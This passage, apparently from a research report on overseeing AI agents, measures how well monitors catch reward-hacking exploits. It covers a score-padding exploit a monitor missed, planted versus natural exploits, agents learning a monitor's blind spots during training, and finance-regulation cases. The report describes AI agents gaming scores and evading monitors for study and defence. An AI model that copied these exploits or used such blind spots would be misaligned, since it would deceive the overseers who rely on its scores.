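| Gemini, general definition | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Simple program | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The AUROC compares exploits only with honest failures that had inflated scores. Changing Llama's prompt raised its catch rate from 4 to 13, but mostly because it flagged more of everything. Gemini separated the two groups better, with an AUROC of 0.80, but the 95% interval is wide (0.66 to 0.93) because there were only 14 exploits. The program's near-perfect score is unsurprising because it used the same definitions of an attempt that were used to produce the labels.

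In a larger set of episodes, Llama's false alarms seemed to have little to do with inflated scores. When given a list of the known exploits, Llama flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. In almost all of those failures, the score understated the agent's progress because the agent had done work and forgotten to mark it complete.

### An exploit the monitor described but did not flag

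Kezendirane kept one type of exploit out of both prompts. In this exploit, an agent has finished two of its four required orders, so its score is 50%. It then adds two unrelated orders to the list and completes them. Its score rises to 67% because it has finished four of six orders, though it has still done only half the required work.

Gemini flagged none of the first five examples of this exploit and none of 25 new ones. Of its 100 explanations for the new examples, 82 mentioned the extra orders, but it treated them as part of an incomplete task, even with the prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score. With that prompt and a log of the agent's actions, it flagged 7 of 25 honest failures but none of the new exploit examples.

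Llama scored much better, but its explanations were wrong. Given the list of known exploits and the same log, it flagged all 25 examples and none of the 25 honest failures. Every explanation claimed that the agent had removed required orders, when it had added unrelated ones. A reviewer could still use these alarms, but would be looking for removals that never happened. When Llama also received a summary of how each action had changed the order list, it flagged 15 of the honest failures as well. An overseer who tests a monitor should therefore read a sample of its explanations before crediting it with recognising a new exploit.

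All the examples of the withheld exploit came from one script. Gemini also ran with minimal reasoning, so a stronger monitor might have worked out the effect of the extra orders. Even so, the experiment shows that a monitor can perform well on known exploits and fail to flag a new one despite receiving all the relevant evidence.

### Planted and natural exploits

The overseer needs many exploits to run such a test. *Natural* exploits, which an agent tried without encouragement, are the most realistic, but they may be rare and belong to only a few types. The overseer can instead *plant* exploits by writing them into honest transcripts, or *elicit* them by telling an agent to cheat.

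In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used both natural and planted exploits in HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research. Agents rarely cheated when told not to, and those that did used only a few methods. The researchers therefore had a language model, GLM-5.2, plant exploits in 128 transcripts and change the later computer output to match. For example, a planted exploit might add the test data to the training data or edit the scoring program to keep only the best result. Two other models audited each planted exploit, and people settled disagreements between the two.

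The other 41 transcripts contained natural exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for candidates, and human auditors checked what it found. The natural set is probably too easy, because the auditors would never have seen an exploit that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

A typical transcript had over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was part of an exploit. The monitor had to identify the exact commands that were part of exploits. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it picked were correct. GLM-5.2, which had written the planted exploits, came last of eight models. It found 33%, and 37% of its picks were correct. Length may explain some of the difficulty. Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless activity.

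HackBench contains no fully honest transcripts, so its results don't measure how often a monitor would flag an honest agent. The planted exploits also fall into eight categories based on exploits researchers had already seen, so they test whether a monitor can recognize known types in new places.

Planting exploits can also lead to wrong labels. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants opportunities to cheat in command-line tasks and records whether the agent uses them. Every recorded exploit is real, but an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest, so the measured rates of cheating are lower bounds. If an overseer tested a monitor against these labels, catching an exploit that wasn't planted would count as a false alarm.

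Elicited exploits may differ from natural ones in a more basic way. *Do Prompt-Elicited Trajectories Reflect Training-Time Reward Hacking?* (2026) examined programming tasks and, according to Kezendirane, found that monitors trained on elicited exploits often fail to recognise those that arise during reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that an agent told to cheat can repeat or discuss its instructions, whereas an agent that learned a shortcut through training may just use it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland similarly found that telling models to hide an influence made it easier to detect.

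METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had been using language models to monitor its own evaluations but had no reliable labels to check the monitors against. It released MALT (METR, 2025), a dataset of natural and prompted exploits, along with runs that reviewers had confirmed were harmless. An overseer with a dataset like this can calculate separate catch rates for natural and prompted exploits, and should put more weight on the rate for natural ones.

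Quan and colleagues included MALT in their collection of 92,761 entries. Their main test used 5,021 free-form cases from six of the datasets, and the best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962. However, the four strongest detectors with full results did worse on MALT and TRACE, two datasets of long records of agents using tools. Their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower than on the rest, and their catch rates were 25 to 28 points lower.

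The difference can't be attributed to tool use alone, because the datasets also vary in length, types of exploit and labelling. Quan and colleagues kept the labels that came with each dataset, so some of the monitor's apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. A company that monitors an agent that uses tools should still expect a lower catch rate than the overall 0.962.

### Estimating how many exploits two monitors missed

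Once a monitor is in use, nobody has a complete list of exploits to compare it with. If a second monitor examines the same cases, a method that ecologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of how many exploits both monitors missed.

Suppose monitor A flags 60 exploits that reviewers confirm, and monitor B flags 50. Of these, 30 are the same. Monitor B has found 30 of A's 60 exploits, or half of them. If B also finds half of all exploits, then its 50 must be half of the total:

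estimated total = A's exploits × B's exploits / exploits found by both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the monitors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different exploits, so they missed about 20. The number missed could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 35 because of chance.

The calculation assumes that exploits A missed are no harder for B to find than any others. This is rarely true, since both monitors usually find the obvious exploits and struggle with the subtle ones. Suppose there were another 40 exploits that neither monitor could recognise. A would still find 60 and B would find 50, with 30 found by both. The estimate of how many both missed would still be 20, but the true number would be 60.

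Kezendirane's results contain a shared blind spot of this sort. The simple program found all 14 known exploits, and Gemini, with the general definition, found 9 of them. The estimated total is 14 × 9 / 9 = 14, which correctly implies that together they missed none. If the set had also included the 25 examples of the withheld exploit, neither monitor would have flagged any of them, and the estimate would still have been 14 despite the 25 missed exploits.

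The estimate can also be too high if the two monitors look for different things. Specialists like those in *hacktrace*, one for edited tests and one for copied outputs, would catch few of the same exploits. If A and B had only 5 exploits in common instead of 30, the estimated total would be 600. Calculating a separate estimate for each type of exploit reduces this error. An overseer should choose two monitors that use different evidence, such as customer calls and the agent's actions, so that they are less likely to miss the same kinds of exploit. If they do, the estimate is a minimum.

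### What a good result allows an overseer to claim

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the exploits of a withheld type, one it was not built to find, at a 2% false-alarm rate. The overseer can't claim from this that it would catch 90% of all unforeseen exploits, because the test covered only one type of exploit, one version of the agent, and one set of evidence available to the monitor.

When testing whether a monitor catches new types of exploit, the number of types matters more than the number of examples. Two hundred examples of false duplicates give a precise catch rate for that type, but they amount to only one trial of how the monitor handles a new type. If the test is repeated with ten types and the monitor catches most examples of eight, it has succeeded in eight of ten trials. Even then, people had already thought of all ten types, and undiscovered types may be harder to recognise.

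A bad result is more conclusive than a good one. If the monitor misses nearly every example of one withheld type, the tester knows it has a blind spot and can describe it. She may be able to fix the blind spot by adding those examples to the monitor's training, but she then needs to withhold a new type for the next test.

The choice of honest cases also limits what the test can show. If they include only successful work, the false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how many honest failures the monitor would flag.

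### When the watched system changes

A monitor's catch rate also depends on which model produced the exploits. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared exploits by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with exploits by two versions of it that they had first taught to follow written rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. They then trained all three models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, and the two that had been taught the rules still learned to cheat.

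The researchers tested the models on the impossible contest problems from ImpossibleBench, where any pass is an exploit. The monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each transcript with the reasoning removed. At a threshold set for 2% false alarms, it caught 86% of 232 exploits by gpt-oss-20b but only 61% of 294 by the versions taught the rules. A company that had tested its monitor only on the original model would have overestimated the catch rate for the others by 25 percentage points.

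The threshold is uncertain because it was based on 187 honest episodes, and 2% of 187 is fewer than four. All 187 were successful solutions written before the models learned to cheat, so the false-alarm rate on later work or honest failures could differ. The drop was also specific to this monitor. Two stronger monitors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, caught most exploits by all the models on these problems.

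On a second test, which used bug repairs, all three monitors caught fewer exploits by the versions taught the rules. But on the 70 repairs where every model had cheated, the catch rates were about the same. Most of the difference came from which tasks the models cheated on, so there is little evidence that they had learned to disguise their exploits. An overseer can make the same check by comparing versions of the agent on a fixed set of tasks as well as on all its work. If the monitor catches fewer exploits, the comparison shows whether she needs to cover new tasks or whether the monitor now misses exploits it used to catch.

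A monitor can also become less reliable because developers use its verdicts to train the agent. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared real monitors with a simulated one that gave correct labels except for random mistakes. At 70% or 90% accuracy, the simulated monitor suppressed cheating as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. An agent can learn which kind of exploit a real monitor misses, which it can't do when the mistakes are random. Accuracy measured before training was therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would work during training.

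This deterioration does not always happen. *hacktrace* reports that its monitor remained accurate while the agent trained against it, and that cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. To find out whether her own monitor deteriorates, the overseer has to repeat the test with fresh exploits and fresh honest work from each new version of the agent.

Between tests, the number of alarms is not a reliable measure of cheating, because a fall could mean that the agent is cheating less or that the monitor is missing more. A second monitor helps to tell which. Suppose that after an update, monitor A's confirmed exploits fall from 60 a month to 20, monitor B's fall from 50 to 45, and the number found by both falls from 30 to 9. A used to catch 60% of the exploits that B found and now catches 20%. The total number of exploits can be estimated by multiplying the two monitors' counts and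 dividing by the number found by both. This gives 100 both before the update (60 × 50 / 30) and after it (20 × 45 / 9). The agent is probably cheating as much as before, and monitor A now misses much more of it. If the update had also created exploits that neither monitor could recognise, they would not have changed any of these numbers.

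## What detection delay costs in finance and regulation

When a monitor misses an exploit, the harm continues until something else reveals the exploit, so the total harm depends on how long that takes and whether the exploit grows in the meantime. Financial and energy regulators have some of the best-dated records of such harm, because a firm's orders show when it started and stopped a strategy. People designed the strategies in the cases below, so these cases are evidence about the harm from delay, not about how AI systems behave.

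### Where the time goes

An overseer can divide the life of an exploit into three periods:

- **Start to signal** ends with the first evidence that somebody could have noticed.
- **Signal to recognition** ends when someone able to stop the exploit understands what it is.
- **Recognition to stop** ends when the exploit no longer works.

Detection delay covers the time up to recognition, but the harm continues until the stop.

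Suppose that on 1 March the support agent starts closing tickets early. Complaints start to rise 9 days later, on 10 March. A manager works out why on 20 April, after another 41 days, and the company changes the measure on 1 May, 11 days after that. A more sensitive monitor could have saved at most the first 9 of these 61 days, because the company had the evidence from 10 March but nobody understood it until 20 April.

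Dividing the delay into stages shows which remedy would have helped. Volkswagen's diesels had been on sale for about five years before the ICCT tested them on the road, and the notice of violation came about two years after that, so an earlier independent measurement would have helped most.

### How the harm adds up

Total harm is the harm on each day, added up from the start of the exploit to the stop. If the daily harm stays the same, the calculation is simple:

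total harm = daily harm × days

If the daily harm keeps doubling, the total is:

total harm = starting daily harm × (doubling time / 0.693) × (2^(days / doubling time) − 1)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The table compares two exploits that both start at $100,000 a day. One stays at that level and the other doubles every 30 days.

| Days until the stop | Constant harm | Harm that doubles every 30 days |
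|---|---|---|
| 30 | $3 million | $4.3 million |
| 90 | $9 million | $30 million |
| 150 | $15 million | $134 million |
| 180 | $18 million | $273 million |

Stopping on day 150 instead of day 180 saves $3 million if the harm is constant and about $138 million if it keeps doubling. The two exploits look much alike in the first month, when stopping them would cost the least.

Daily harm grows when other firms copy an exploit, or when its owner applies it to more accounts, customers or machines. It levels off when the exploit reaches a limit, such as the number of shares other people will buy or a cap on what each claimant can receive. If the doubling exploit reached its limit on day 90, at $800,000 a day, it would cost $102 million by day 180 instead of $273 million. An overseer therefore needs to estimate the daily harm on several dates before projecting a trend.

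### JPMorgan's bids in the electricity markets

The best-documented case of an exploited payment rule comes from the US electricity markets. Most of the facts below come from *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), in which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a settlement with an energy subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan. The subsidiary admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking any rule.

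California's grid operator, California ISO, buys power a day ahead. It guarantees that any plant its software selects will recover at least the price it bid, even if the market price is lower, so that a plant does not lose money by being available. But the guarantee covers the plant's bid, not its actual cost, and a plant could bid up to twice its estimated cost for its minimum output.

JPMorgan controlled some old gas plants that cost more to run than the market price of about $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour, so the software seldom selected them. In September 2010, it began a new strategy at two of them:

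1. It bid about $90 for the plant's minimum output, the most the rules allowed.
2. It offered to pay the operator $30 per megawatt-hour to take any power above the minimum. This lowered the plant's average price, and the software selected it.
3. On the day itself, it bought back the extra power, so the plant ran at its minimum.
4. The buy-back set one factor in the payment formula to zero. The formula then ignored what the plant had earned in the market, and JPMorgan received its full bid as well as the market revenue for the same power.

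On 22 September, one plant earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other operating costs, a loss of $34,605. A guarantee payment of $159,987 turned this into a profit of $125,382.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2009 | California ISO starts using the flawed formula |
| 8 September 2010 | JPMorgan begins the strategy |
| January 2011 | California ISO first notices suspicious bids |
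| 25 March 2011 | California ISO files a rule change |
| Early April 2011 | JPMorgan begins a different strategy |
| March to November 2012 | JPMorgan uses four more strategies |
| 30 July 2013 | FERC approves the settlement |

A signal appeared about four months after the exploitation began, and the operator needed less than three more months to recognise the exploit and file a patch. California ISO's *Motion for Leave to Answer Protests and Answer to Protests and Comments* (2012) called the operator's error "virtually undetectable until exploited". This is hard to accept completely, since the formula was in a published manual and JPMorgan's traders had worked out how to use it. Searching the formula for loopholes might have revealed the exploit before September 2010.

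The two plants collected $34.6 million in guarantee payments over about six months, or roughly $190,000 a day, though they may have been due some of that anyway. We would not expect daily payments to grow with two plants and a cap on bids, and they fell from an average of about $210,000 until the end of December to about $150,000 afterwards. To collect more, JPMorgan had to add plants, and it extended the strategy to four more in January 2011. An internal "blue sky" estimate was that using the strategy at all of JPMorgan's Californian plants would bring in $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profit by 2018.

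### One patch after another

FERC counted twelve strategies, nine in California's market and three in the Midwest's, and found that JPMorgan began ten of them while the investigation was under way. In one, which started within about a week of the March patch, JPMorgan offered very cheap power for the last hours of one day and then bid $999 per megawatt-hour for the first two hours of the next. The software scheduled one day at a time, and a large plant cannot power down instantly, so the operator had to keep buying after midnight at $999 when the market price was about $12. JPMorgan collected about $26 million in guarantee payments between 1 April and 18 June.

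As in Liu and colleagues' simulations, the patches left in place the reward, here a guarantee based on the firm's own bid. A rule that addressed the reward directly did better. It let the operator pay plants the market rate instead of their bid when the grid needed those particular plants for reliability. When an exploit earns nothing, a delay in detecting it adds no losses. According to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), the rule avoided $227 million of excess costs in 2012, nearly all of it from JPMorgan's plants. The figure is the operator's own, and JPMorgan might have bid differently if it had expected the rule to apply.

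The operators also shortened the time between recognizing a problem and stopping it. In four emergency filings, they asked FERC to make a rule change effective on the day they filed it, and FERC agreed each time. FERC approved the March 2011 change on 4 May. If the old rule had stayed in force until then, another 40 days at $190,000 a day would have cost about $7.6 million at the first two plants alone.

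JPMorgan's answers delayed detection. When California ISO asked about the bids in March and April 2011, the traders said they wanted the software to select their plants and wanted to respond to the market on the day, but they did not mention the guarantee payments. The operator also asked for the spreadsheets JPMorgan used to assess profits, and did not receive one relevant set until October. It fined the firm $486,000 for providing them late, less than three days of payments at the earlier rate.

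A rule about who may investigate can also add delay. As FERC (2012) explained, California's market monitor had to refer any suspected violation to the commission and then stop its own inquiry. Such a rule keeps two investigations from interfering with each other, but it also takes the case away from the people who know it best.

### Keeping the gains or paying them back

If an exploit is lawful and the firm may keep its gains, the firm's profit grows with the delay in detection. At $100,000 a day, an exploit earns $3 million if it lasts 30 days and $18 million if it lasts 180. The firm therefore has a financial incentive to keep the overseer confused and leave the loophole unreported.

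If a regulator can recover the money and impose a fine, the calculation changes:

expected profit = gain − chance of detection × (amount repaid + fine)

JPMorgan repaid $125 million, including interest, and paid a civil penalty of $285 million. If $125 million was its whole gain, the exploit would have been worth trying only if the chance of detection was below 125 / 410, or about 30%. Here is what the same proportions would mean for an exploit that earns $100,000 a day:

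| Chance of detection | Expected profit after 30 days | Expected profit after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery or fine | $3 million | $18 million |
| 10% | $2.0 million | $12.1 million |
| 50% | −$1.9 million | −$11.5 million |

A longer exploit only increases the firm's expected loss if the chance of detection is 50%, but at 10% delay is profitable again, even with a penalty of more than twice the gain. Delay therefore matters less to the firm when gains are recoverable and detection is fairly likely. Delay matters to customers in either case, because they go without the money until somebody returns it.

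FERC could recover the gains because a broad rule against manipulation also covered conduct that broke no specific market rule. JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, a lawyers' commentary, notes that the bids and payments appeared consistent with the operator's rules, which relied on objective formulas. JPMorgan argued that a payment made under a published formula should stand. FERC replies to such arguments that no list of prohibited acts could be complete. Most of the twelve strategies fit the definition of a loophole exploit, which the broad rule made punishable. One also broke a specific rule, because JPMorgan told the Midwest operator that a plant had to run for at least 20 hours when its real minimum was four.

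The repayment came almost three years after the first strategy began. Of that, $124 million went to California's customers at that time, who did not include everyone who had overpaid. The operator also recalculated earlier payments. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) put the expected recovery at $52 million. About $35 million of the overpayments had gone to JPMorgan, and the rest to other generators that had benefited from the same flawed formula.

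Outcomes can vary widely between cases. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* (2025) lists a settlement with Green Plains over natural gas trades in four months of 2023. The company agreed to pay a penalty of $927,900 and restitution of $19,069, so the penalty was almost 49 times the restitution. The company's gain may have been larger than the restitution, because it allegedly sold gas at little or no profit to benefit its other positions.

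India's regulator SEBI ordered a share-trading academy to set aside 5.46 billion rupees in a case about unregistered investment advice. A tribunal reduced the deposit to 1 billion rupees, but the academy did not pay even that, and a court opened criminal proceedings (Apoorva, 2026, *Sebi starts criminal prosecution against Avadhut Sathe, academy*). A long delay in detection gives a firm more time to spend or move the money, so the amount a regulator can recover may shrink as the harm grows.

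### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Harm can also build up too fast for any investigation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes such a case at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, though the cause was a fault and nobody was exploiting a rule. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held code the firm had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders activated it. The old code kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customer's order.

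Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. The trades also moved prices, so other investors paid more or less than they should have. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

The first signal came before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old code. Nobody had acted on them by the time trading began. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff did not normally read them.

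Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, it passed the limit in less than a second, too fast for anyone to respond, but someone who read the emails could have prevented the episode.

An overseer can estimate how quickly she must respond by dividing the loss she can tolerate by the expected rate of harm. If she can tolerate a loss of $1 million, an exploit that costs $100,000 a day gives her ten days, long enough for a person to review the case. At the rate Knight lost money, she would have about six seconds, so the system needs a limit that stops it automatically.

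### The disputed Jane Street case

SEBI's case against the American trading firm Jane Street may be a good example of slow recognition, but its findings are not final. In an interim order of 3 July 2025, SEBI alleged that the firm had manipulated Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. Jane Street allegedly bought the banks' shares and futures to hold up the index while building larger positions in options that would gain when the index fell, and then sold the shares. SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.43 billion rupees, then worth somewhat more than half a billion dollars.

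In its defence, Jane Street says its trading was ordinary index arbitrage, which means trading on differences between the price of an index and the prices of the shares in it. It also points out that the bank shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades (Tiwari, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*).

Jane Street's alleged conduct began in January 2023. *Sebi unravels Jane Street's 'sinister' trades* traces the regulator's interest to April 2024, when the firm sued a rival for hiring away traders who knew a secret and very profitable Indian options strategy. If the allegations are right, about 15 months passed before the regulator took an interest, and it did so only because the firm's lawsuit drew its attention. Sebi issued its order another 15 months later.

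In between, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street 'manipulation' case on 21 October*, reviews by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and SEBI's own surveillance department in December reportedly found no proof that the trades had moved the index to benefit the firm's options. The reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months that the firm says the order examined. The exchange cautioned the firm in February 2025. Jane Street's lawyer says the firm stopped trading for a few weeks, received no explanation of what counted as a "large" position, and resumed.

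If SEBI is right, these reviews were missed chances to recognise an exploit, but if Jane Street is right, there was no exploit and the regulator changed its mind about trades it had already examined. The dates alone don't show which account is correct. In October 2026, a tribunal was still considering whether SEBI must hand over more documents, and Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that SEBI described the matter as at the investigative stage.

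The case also shows why a daily average can mislead. According to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026), the allegations concern only 21 days on which options expired. If the alleged gains all came from those days, they averaged 2.3 billion rupees for each of the 21 days. Stopping the trades a month earlier would have saved a great deal or nothing, depending on whether any of those days fell in that month.

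SEBI has since accused two related Indian firms of a similar scheme in the futures and options of smaller companies (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026). The firms may have copied what they read about Jane Street or come up with the idea independently.

### Statistics on longer frauds and larger losses

Single cases can't show how long exploits usually last. The largest regular survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers people who defraud their own employers. Such fraud involves breaking rules in secret, so loophole exploits may last for more or less time.

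The survey covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, with a median loss of $104,000, according to Dean Dorton's *ACFE's 2026 Report to the Nations Highlights Ongoing Fraud Risks for Organizations*. The median fraud lasted 12 months. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* gives the losses at the two extremes:

| Duration | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | About a third | $40,000 |
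| More than 5 years | 5% | $1.12 million |

The long frauds lasted at least ten times as long as the short ones and cost 28 times as much. A fairly steady rate of theft would produce roughly that difference. If losses had doubled every month, or even every year, the long frauds would have cost far more.

But the table does not prove that delay caused the larger losses. A finance director can steal more each month than a clerk and hide it for longer, so her seniority would explain both the size and the duration. An employee might also take $1 million in one transfer and conceal it for six years. This would count as a long and expensive fraud, although the company would have lost as much if it had discovered the theft within a week. Investigators may also look further back when a case is large, and so find an earlier start. The estimate of about $190,000 a day for JPMorgan's plants is better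 evidence, because it comes from payments within a single case.

Undetected frauds also bias the reported durations. Suppose 100 frauds begin each year. Employers discover 60 of them after a year, and the other 40 run for ten years and end undetected. A survey of known cases would give an average duration of one year, but the true average would be 4.6 years.

Studies of how long cartels last also include only the cartels that somebody found. An authority may be able to prove only the years for which documents survive, which makes a cartel look shorter-lived than it was. If the members fell out and one of them confessed afterwards, the recorded duration ends when they stopped cooperating rather than when the authority found them. The average duration of known cartels is therefore a poor estimate of the detection delay for pricing algorithms that collude without any contact.

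### Making people report the scheme

A tax authority would normally discover a new avoidance scheme from tax returns, months or years after the first customers bought it. By then, many people may have used it. Disclosure duties are meant to shorten this delay by requiring those who know about a scheme to report it.

Since 2004, the UK has required promoters of certain kinds of tax scheme to report them to the tax authority soon after they start offering them. The authority can then study a scheme while its first users are still preparing their returns, and ask for a change in the law if necessary. The United States publishes a list of transactions that it regards as tax avoidance. Taxpayers who use a listed transaction, or a substantially similar one, must report it, and so must their advisers. The list speeds up the discovery of repeated schemes but doesn't cover entirely new ones. A reporting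 duty works better for new schemes if it depends on general signs, such as an adviser who demands secrecy or charges a share of the tax saved.

The duty also makes it illegal to hide a reportable scheme, even if the scheme itself is lawful. The promoter must either reveal the loophole or break a clear rule, and an investigator can prove that a report is missing much more easily than she can prove what Parliament or Congress intended.

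The time such duties save is difficult to measure. The number of reported schemes is a bad guide because it falls both when promoters give up and when they stop reporting. The total tax protected by later changes in the law may overstate the duties' effect, since the authority might have discovered some of those schemes anyway. The best measure would compare the time from a scheme's first sale to the legal change that closed it, before and after the duty began. This would still miss schemes that never came to light, and it would include the effect of other reforms made in the same years.

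Voluntary reports also matter in fraud detection, where tips uncovered 43% of cases, according to Brady Ware's *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights*. Earlier ACFE surveys linked hotlines, surprise audits, financial statement audits and active data analysis to fraud losses and durations at least 50% lower. Companies with these controls may also be better run in other ways, which may explain part of the difference.

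### What carries over to AI systems

The arithmetic and the lessons about stopping an exploit apply no matter who or what found it. A limit that blocks orders works the same way whether old code or a learned strategy generated them, and a rule change that takes effect immediately shortens any exploit of that rule.

JPMorgan's method also resembled reinforcement learning. The firm submitted bids, received daily reports of which ones the software had accepted, and kept using the bidding patterns that made money. A bidding agent trained to maximize profit would receive the same reports and could plausibly discover the same strategies. This is an inference, because none of these cases involved such an agent.

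The claim that harm from AI exploits would grow faster is also an inference. Many companies can use copies of one model, so an exploit learned in training could start at all of them on the same day. The harm would then begin at a high level and might hardly grow afterwards, so the doubling model would describe it badly. An overseer could keep the daily harm small while she waits for a signal by first releasing a new version to only a few customers.

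Fines are less certain to work. They can deter the company that owns an agent, but they affect what the agent learns only if the company includes them in the agent's score. A penalty that arrives three years later plays no part in training that rewards each day's profit. Deterrence therefore depends on the company fearing the fine enough to check its agent, and on a law that lets a regulator recover gains from an exploit nobody intended. FERC's case against JPMorgan, by contrast, relied on evidence that the bank's traders had meant to trigger the payments.

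Disclosure duties have a similar gap, because a company with an opaque optimiser may not know that its agent has found a loophole, whereas a promoter knows what he is selling. OpenAI could not have reported its models' misuse of an internal system before a crash revealed it. Tips may also be less common, because there may be no colleague who watched the agent plan the exploit.

A regulator could require companies to report unexplained changes in results. California ISO, for example, might have asked plants to report when they suddenly earned more from guarantee payments than from the market, which happened at JPMorgan's two plants in the first month.

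## Choosing sample sizes and alarm thresholds

When a company reports an unexplained change or a monitor flags a case, the overseer has to decide whether the evidence justifies an investigation. If she investigates too readily, her staff spend most of their time on honest cases, but if she waits for certainty, the exploit keeps doing harm.

### When exploits are rare

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs, of which 100 contain exploits. A monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the exploits, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest runs. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are real, so its precision is about 8%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, gives the general formula:

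precision = (exploit rate × catch rate) / (exploit rate × catch rate + honest rate × false-alarm rate)

A better catch rate would hardly improve precision. Catching all 100 exploits would raise it only to 9%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15%. For half of its flags to be actual exploits, the monitor could flag only 90 honest runs, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of software that looks for intruders in computer networks.

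Current models also have this problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models detect faulty citations. If 2% of citations are faulty, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4%, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false alarms. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the faulty citations, but their precision was below 3% because they flagged so many sound ones.

### Two-stage review

Usually, a fast monitor examines every run, and a slower, more careful reviewer, either a person or a stronger model, examines only the runs the monitor flags. If the two make mistakes independently, the catch rate of the whole process is the product of their catch rates, and the same holds for false-alarm rates.

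*Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which 5% of cases are real and a second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. The table applies that second stage, and two others from *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), to the 1,089 flagged runs above. Dubey had planned on a language-model judge that caught 90% of failures with 2% false alarms, but the one he measured on 161 labelled prompts caught 55% with 5% false alarms.

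| Second stage | Exploits still flagged | Honest runs still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Example in *Agentic Security* (85% and 10%) | 77 | 100 | 43% |
| Dubey's assumed judge (90% and 2%) | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| Dubey's measured judge (55% and 5%) | 49 | 52 | 49% |

The measured judge removes most of the false alarms but also discards 41 of the 90 exploits that the first monitor had caught. Precision does not account for these lost exploits. The judge still saves a lot of labour: if a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, reviewing 1,089 flags takes about 180 hours, while reviewing 101 takes about 17.

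The calculation fails if both stages make the same mistakes. Suppose the second stage in *Agentic Security* flagged 60%, instead of 10%, of the honest runs that the first had wrongly flagged. About 600 of them would remain flagged, and precision would be 11%. The stages can easily share mistakes when they use the same model with different prompts.

Requiring two detectors to agree before raising a flag can also miss cases when the detectors have different strengths. Dubey's judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of cases where corrupted content had misled the agent. His cheap monitor caught all the corrupted-content cases in the same data. Requiring both to agree would therefore miss 82% of those cases.

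The first stage can also settle the clear cases and pass on only the doubtful ones. In *StepShield* (2026), a filter for AI agents' actions did this and sent 25.8% of steps to a language model, which cut the cost by 74.2% if the filter costs nothing. Such a filter may miss an unfamiliar kind of exploit, and then the second stage never examines it. The overseer therefore needs to check some unflagged runs.

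### What a clean audit allows

Suppose she examines 300 runs chosen at random and finds no exploit. If 1% of all runs were exploits, the chance of 300 clean ones would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For any reasonably large sample:

highest plausible rate = 3 / number of clean cases

A rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 exploits in 100,000 runs. To rule out a rate above the example's 0.1%, she needs 3,000 clean cases. If she finds one exploit among her 300, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.6%. She can't discard that case and restart the count.

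The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every exploit they see. If they recognise only half, 300 clean cases are consistent with a rate of up to 2%. They might recognise far fewer when the exploit is one nobody foresaw, so they should check results as well as read the transcript, for example by telephoning the customer.

Random selection matters because nobody knows where an unforeseen exploit will be. An auditor who picks the 300 most suspicious tickets will probably find more of the exploits she knows about, but her sample may miss a new exploit that lacks the familiar signs. Finding no exploits in that sample would give her no evidence about the tickets she had no reason to pick.

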